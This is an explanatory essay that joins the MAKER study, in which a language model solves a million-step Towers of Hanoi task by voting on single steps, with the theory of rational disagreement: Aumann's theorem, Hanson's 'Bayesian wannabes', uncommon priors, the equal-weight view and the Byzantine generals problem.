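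Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that what a person believes depends partly on accidents, such as her recent thoughts and the assumptions she started from. If she does not know which of these thoughts and assumptions are most reliable, she should average over as many as she can, and consulting other people's opinions is an easy way to do so.

Averaging repeated attempts does not remove a bias they all share, such as that of the woman who misread a tenth of her memories. Including a colleague with a different error rate would reduce the bias, but a colleague with the same error rate would only repeat it.

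### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake by voting on small steps. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, a model working alone would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

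The system, which the researchers call MAKER, has three components:

- *One step per call.* Each call to the model supplies the current position, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
- *Voting.* The system collects answers to the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
- *Discarding.* It throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them.

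The voting rule uses attempts efficiently because it asks for more only when the answers conflict. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers are the same. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

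1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

When each answer is right 90% of the time, requiring one answer to lead by three votes gives an error rate of 0.14% and takes 3.7 votes on average. A majority vote among three answers, which takes nearly as many votes, is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each answer instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, requiring a lead of three would get all 1,048,575 steps right with a probability of about 99.9%, provided the errors are independent.

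Meyerson and colleagues' system completed the puzzle without an error, using a lead of three and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Asking for several moves per call would make the cost rise exponentially with the number of moves, because long answers rarely match exactly.

The errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and less often when they discarded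 such answers. Long or malformed answers seem to indicate that the model has become confused, and its other reasoning is then probably unreliable too. For tasks where discarding is not enough, the researchers suggest rewording the question between attempts, much as a person might check a sum by adding the column from the bottom up.

The result depends on features of the puzzle that many tasks lack. Every step has one correct answer, the model can find it from a short description, and a program can tell whether two answers match. The researchers also knew the correct moves in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate and use it to choose the lead. They gave the model the strategy because they wanted to study how reliably it carries out a plan, separately from whether it can devise one. If the strategy had been wrong, the calls would have agreed on wrong moves. Repeating a decision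 would likewise not protect a treasurer from a mistaken view of her charity's purpose.

The researchers, most of whom work at the technology company Cognizant, acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They leave open which important problems can be broken into such small steps. A single successful run also doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

### Why a lasting disagreement is about error

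Independent human reasoners can also compare their answers, but they often still disagree afterwards. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians cannot disagree if they have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's credences. With a common prior, they would have the same credences if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that both know these credences, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

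Cowen and Hanson explain the proof with two witnesses who see a car speed away. Mary estimates that the car is three years old, the other witness estimates six, and both estimates are common knowledge. This could be true in many situations. In some Mary had a clear view, and in others she is relying on what she knows about cars, but in all of them she has good reason to estimate three years. If she knew only that she was in one of these situations, she would therefore still estimate three, and the other witness would likewise still estimate six. But then they would have the same information, and with a common prior they would have to give the same estimate, so estimates that are common knowledge cannot differ.

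Aumann's result assumes Bayesians who never miscalculate. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) extends it to reasoners who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. A "Bayesian wannabe" can imagine being a perfect Bayesian and wants her estimates to be as close as possible to the ones she would then have. If two wannabes agree that their estimates meet certain easily checked consistency requirements, they can knowingly disagree about a matter of fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

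A simplified version shows the connection. Define each witness's error as the gap between their actual estimate and the one a perfect Bayesian would make from the same information. Averaged over all the situations in which their opinions are common knowledge, the perfect estimates of both witnesses must come to the same number, A, because they share a prior. So

3 = A + Mary's average error
6 = A + the other witness's average error

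and their average errors must differ by three years. Now add one consistency requirement, that nobody expects their own estimates to be too high or too low on average. (Anyone who did could simply correct them.) Mary must then think that her own average error is 0 and that the other witness's is +3. He must think that his is 0 and hers is −3. They disagree about their average errors by exactly as much as they disagree about the car.

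An average error is taken over all the situations, so it does not depend on which one is real. Someone with enough computing power could work it out without seeing the car, so Mary's view from the window is evidence about the car but not about this average. An earlier draft of Hanson (1997) was titled "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information". Two people may differ at first because they have seen different things, but if they still differ after each has taken full account of the other's opinion, at least one of them must be mistaken about how well they reason.

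### Testing the assumptions

Some of the assumptions are less demanding than they look. The witnesses can slightly doubt whether they heard each other correctly or whether both are honest, and the theory then allows only a small disagreement. They can also have many biases, if some part of each person's thinking can treat the biased impressions as data and correct for them. Cowen and Hanson compare this to a company whose employees are irrational but whose chief executive corrects for that in its official statements.

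*Agreeing to disagree politically* reports that two Bayesians will probably agree to within ε after exchanging about 1/ε² messages, assuming no other evidence arrives in the meantime. For example, about 100 messages would probably bring their credences within 0.1 of each other. The number of messages does not depend on how much each person knows.

The assumption of a common prior matters much more. If the two witnesses would disagree even with the same information, learning each other's opinions may not lead them to agree. Philosophers and economists dispute whether rational people can have different priors. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that a person can consistently have a prior that differs from other people's only if she holds odd beliefs about its origin. Mary would have to think that her prior would have been different only if the chances of the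 relevant events had been different, while other people's priors vary for reasons unrelated to those chances. This is hard to believe if she thinks that genes and upbringing shaped everyone's priors in much the same way.

People seem to treat themselves as exceptions. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. That is just possible if a few professors are much worse than the rest. But in a survey of sociologists, almost half expected to become one of the top ten leaders in the field, and nearly all of those who expected this must have been wrong.

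The theorem also assumes that Hanson's wannabes agree that their estimates pass the consistency checks. A tired or biased person can think that hers pass when they do not, so the theorem does not predict that real people will agree. According to Cowen and Hanson, if Mary can predict that the other witness's next estimate will be higher than the one she has just given, somebody is failing to use the available information. In experiments, people can usually make such predictions.

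Even perfect agreement would not show that the witnesses were right, since they might share a mistaken belief about when the manufacturer changed its headlights.

### What to do about another person's answer

Hanson's theorem implies that something is wrong with a lasting disagreement, but it doesn't determine how each person should change her mind. In 2007 Elga proposed a rule that philosophers call the equal-weight view. When a person learns that someone disagrees with her, her credence that she is the one who is right should equal the credence she would have had in this before thinking about the question, supposing that such a disagreement would arise. If she considered the other person equally reliable, she should now think that each of them is equally likely to be right. The rule relies on Independence, because she may not use her disputed reasoning to show that the other person made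 the mistake.

Take the two friends who add up a restaurant bill. Suppose that each gets the right total 90% of the time, that their errors are independent and that they never make the same mistake. One gets $43 and the other $45. Before they started, the chance that only the first would be right was 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the chance that only the second would be right was the same. The chance that both would be wrong was 0.01. Given that they disagree, each total should get a credence of

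0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.47

which leaves about 0.05 for the possibility that both are wrong. If the second friend had been right only 80% of the time, the figures would be 0.64 for $43, 0.29 for $45 and 0.07 for neither. "Equal weight" is therefore appropriate only between people who are equally reliable.

The circumstances also matter. If the second friend calculated a share larger than the whole bill, the first friend need not give that answer a credence of 0.47, because even before doing the calculation herself she would have thought that anyone who got such an answer had probably made a mistake.

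Miller objects that splitting the difference assumes that both friends made mistakes that exactly cancel. This is very unlikely, and nothing in their situation suggests it. The objection is decisive against settling on $44, a total that neither friend got. But the equal-weight view divides the friends' confidence between $43 and $45 rather than averaging the totals. Averaging makes sense for quantities such as the age of a car, where each estimate is likely to be somewhat wrong and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

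Miller is right that two people are too few to outvote an error. The friends can use the equal-weight view to decide how confident to be, but it leaves them almost evenly divided and does not find the slip. Miller compares them to the generals in a problem from computer science, some of whom may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. A faulty processor can also send conflicting messages. To guarantee that the loyal generals reach the same decision despite t traitors, there must be at least 3t + 1 generals, so one traitor requires at least four. If nobody can forge or alter a message without being caught, a simple majority of loyal generals is enough.

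Friends at a restaurant can show one another their working, so they need only one more opinion. Suppose a third friend, also right 90% of the time, adds up the bill separately and gets $43. If two wrong totals match 5% of the time, the credence in $43 should rise from 0.47 to about 0.99. But if the third friend started from the first friend's subtotals, any slip in those subtotals will appear in both totals, so her agreement is much weaker evidence.
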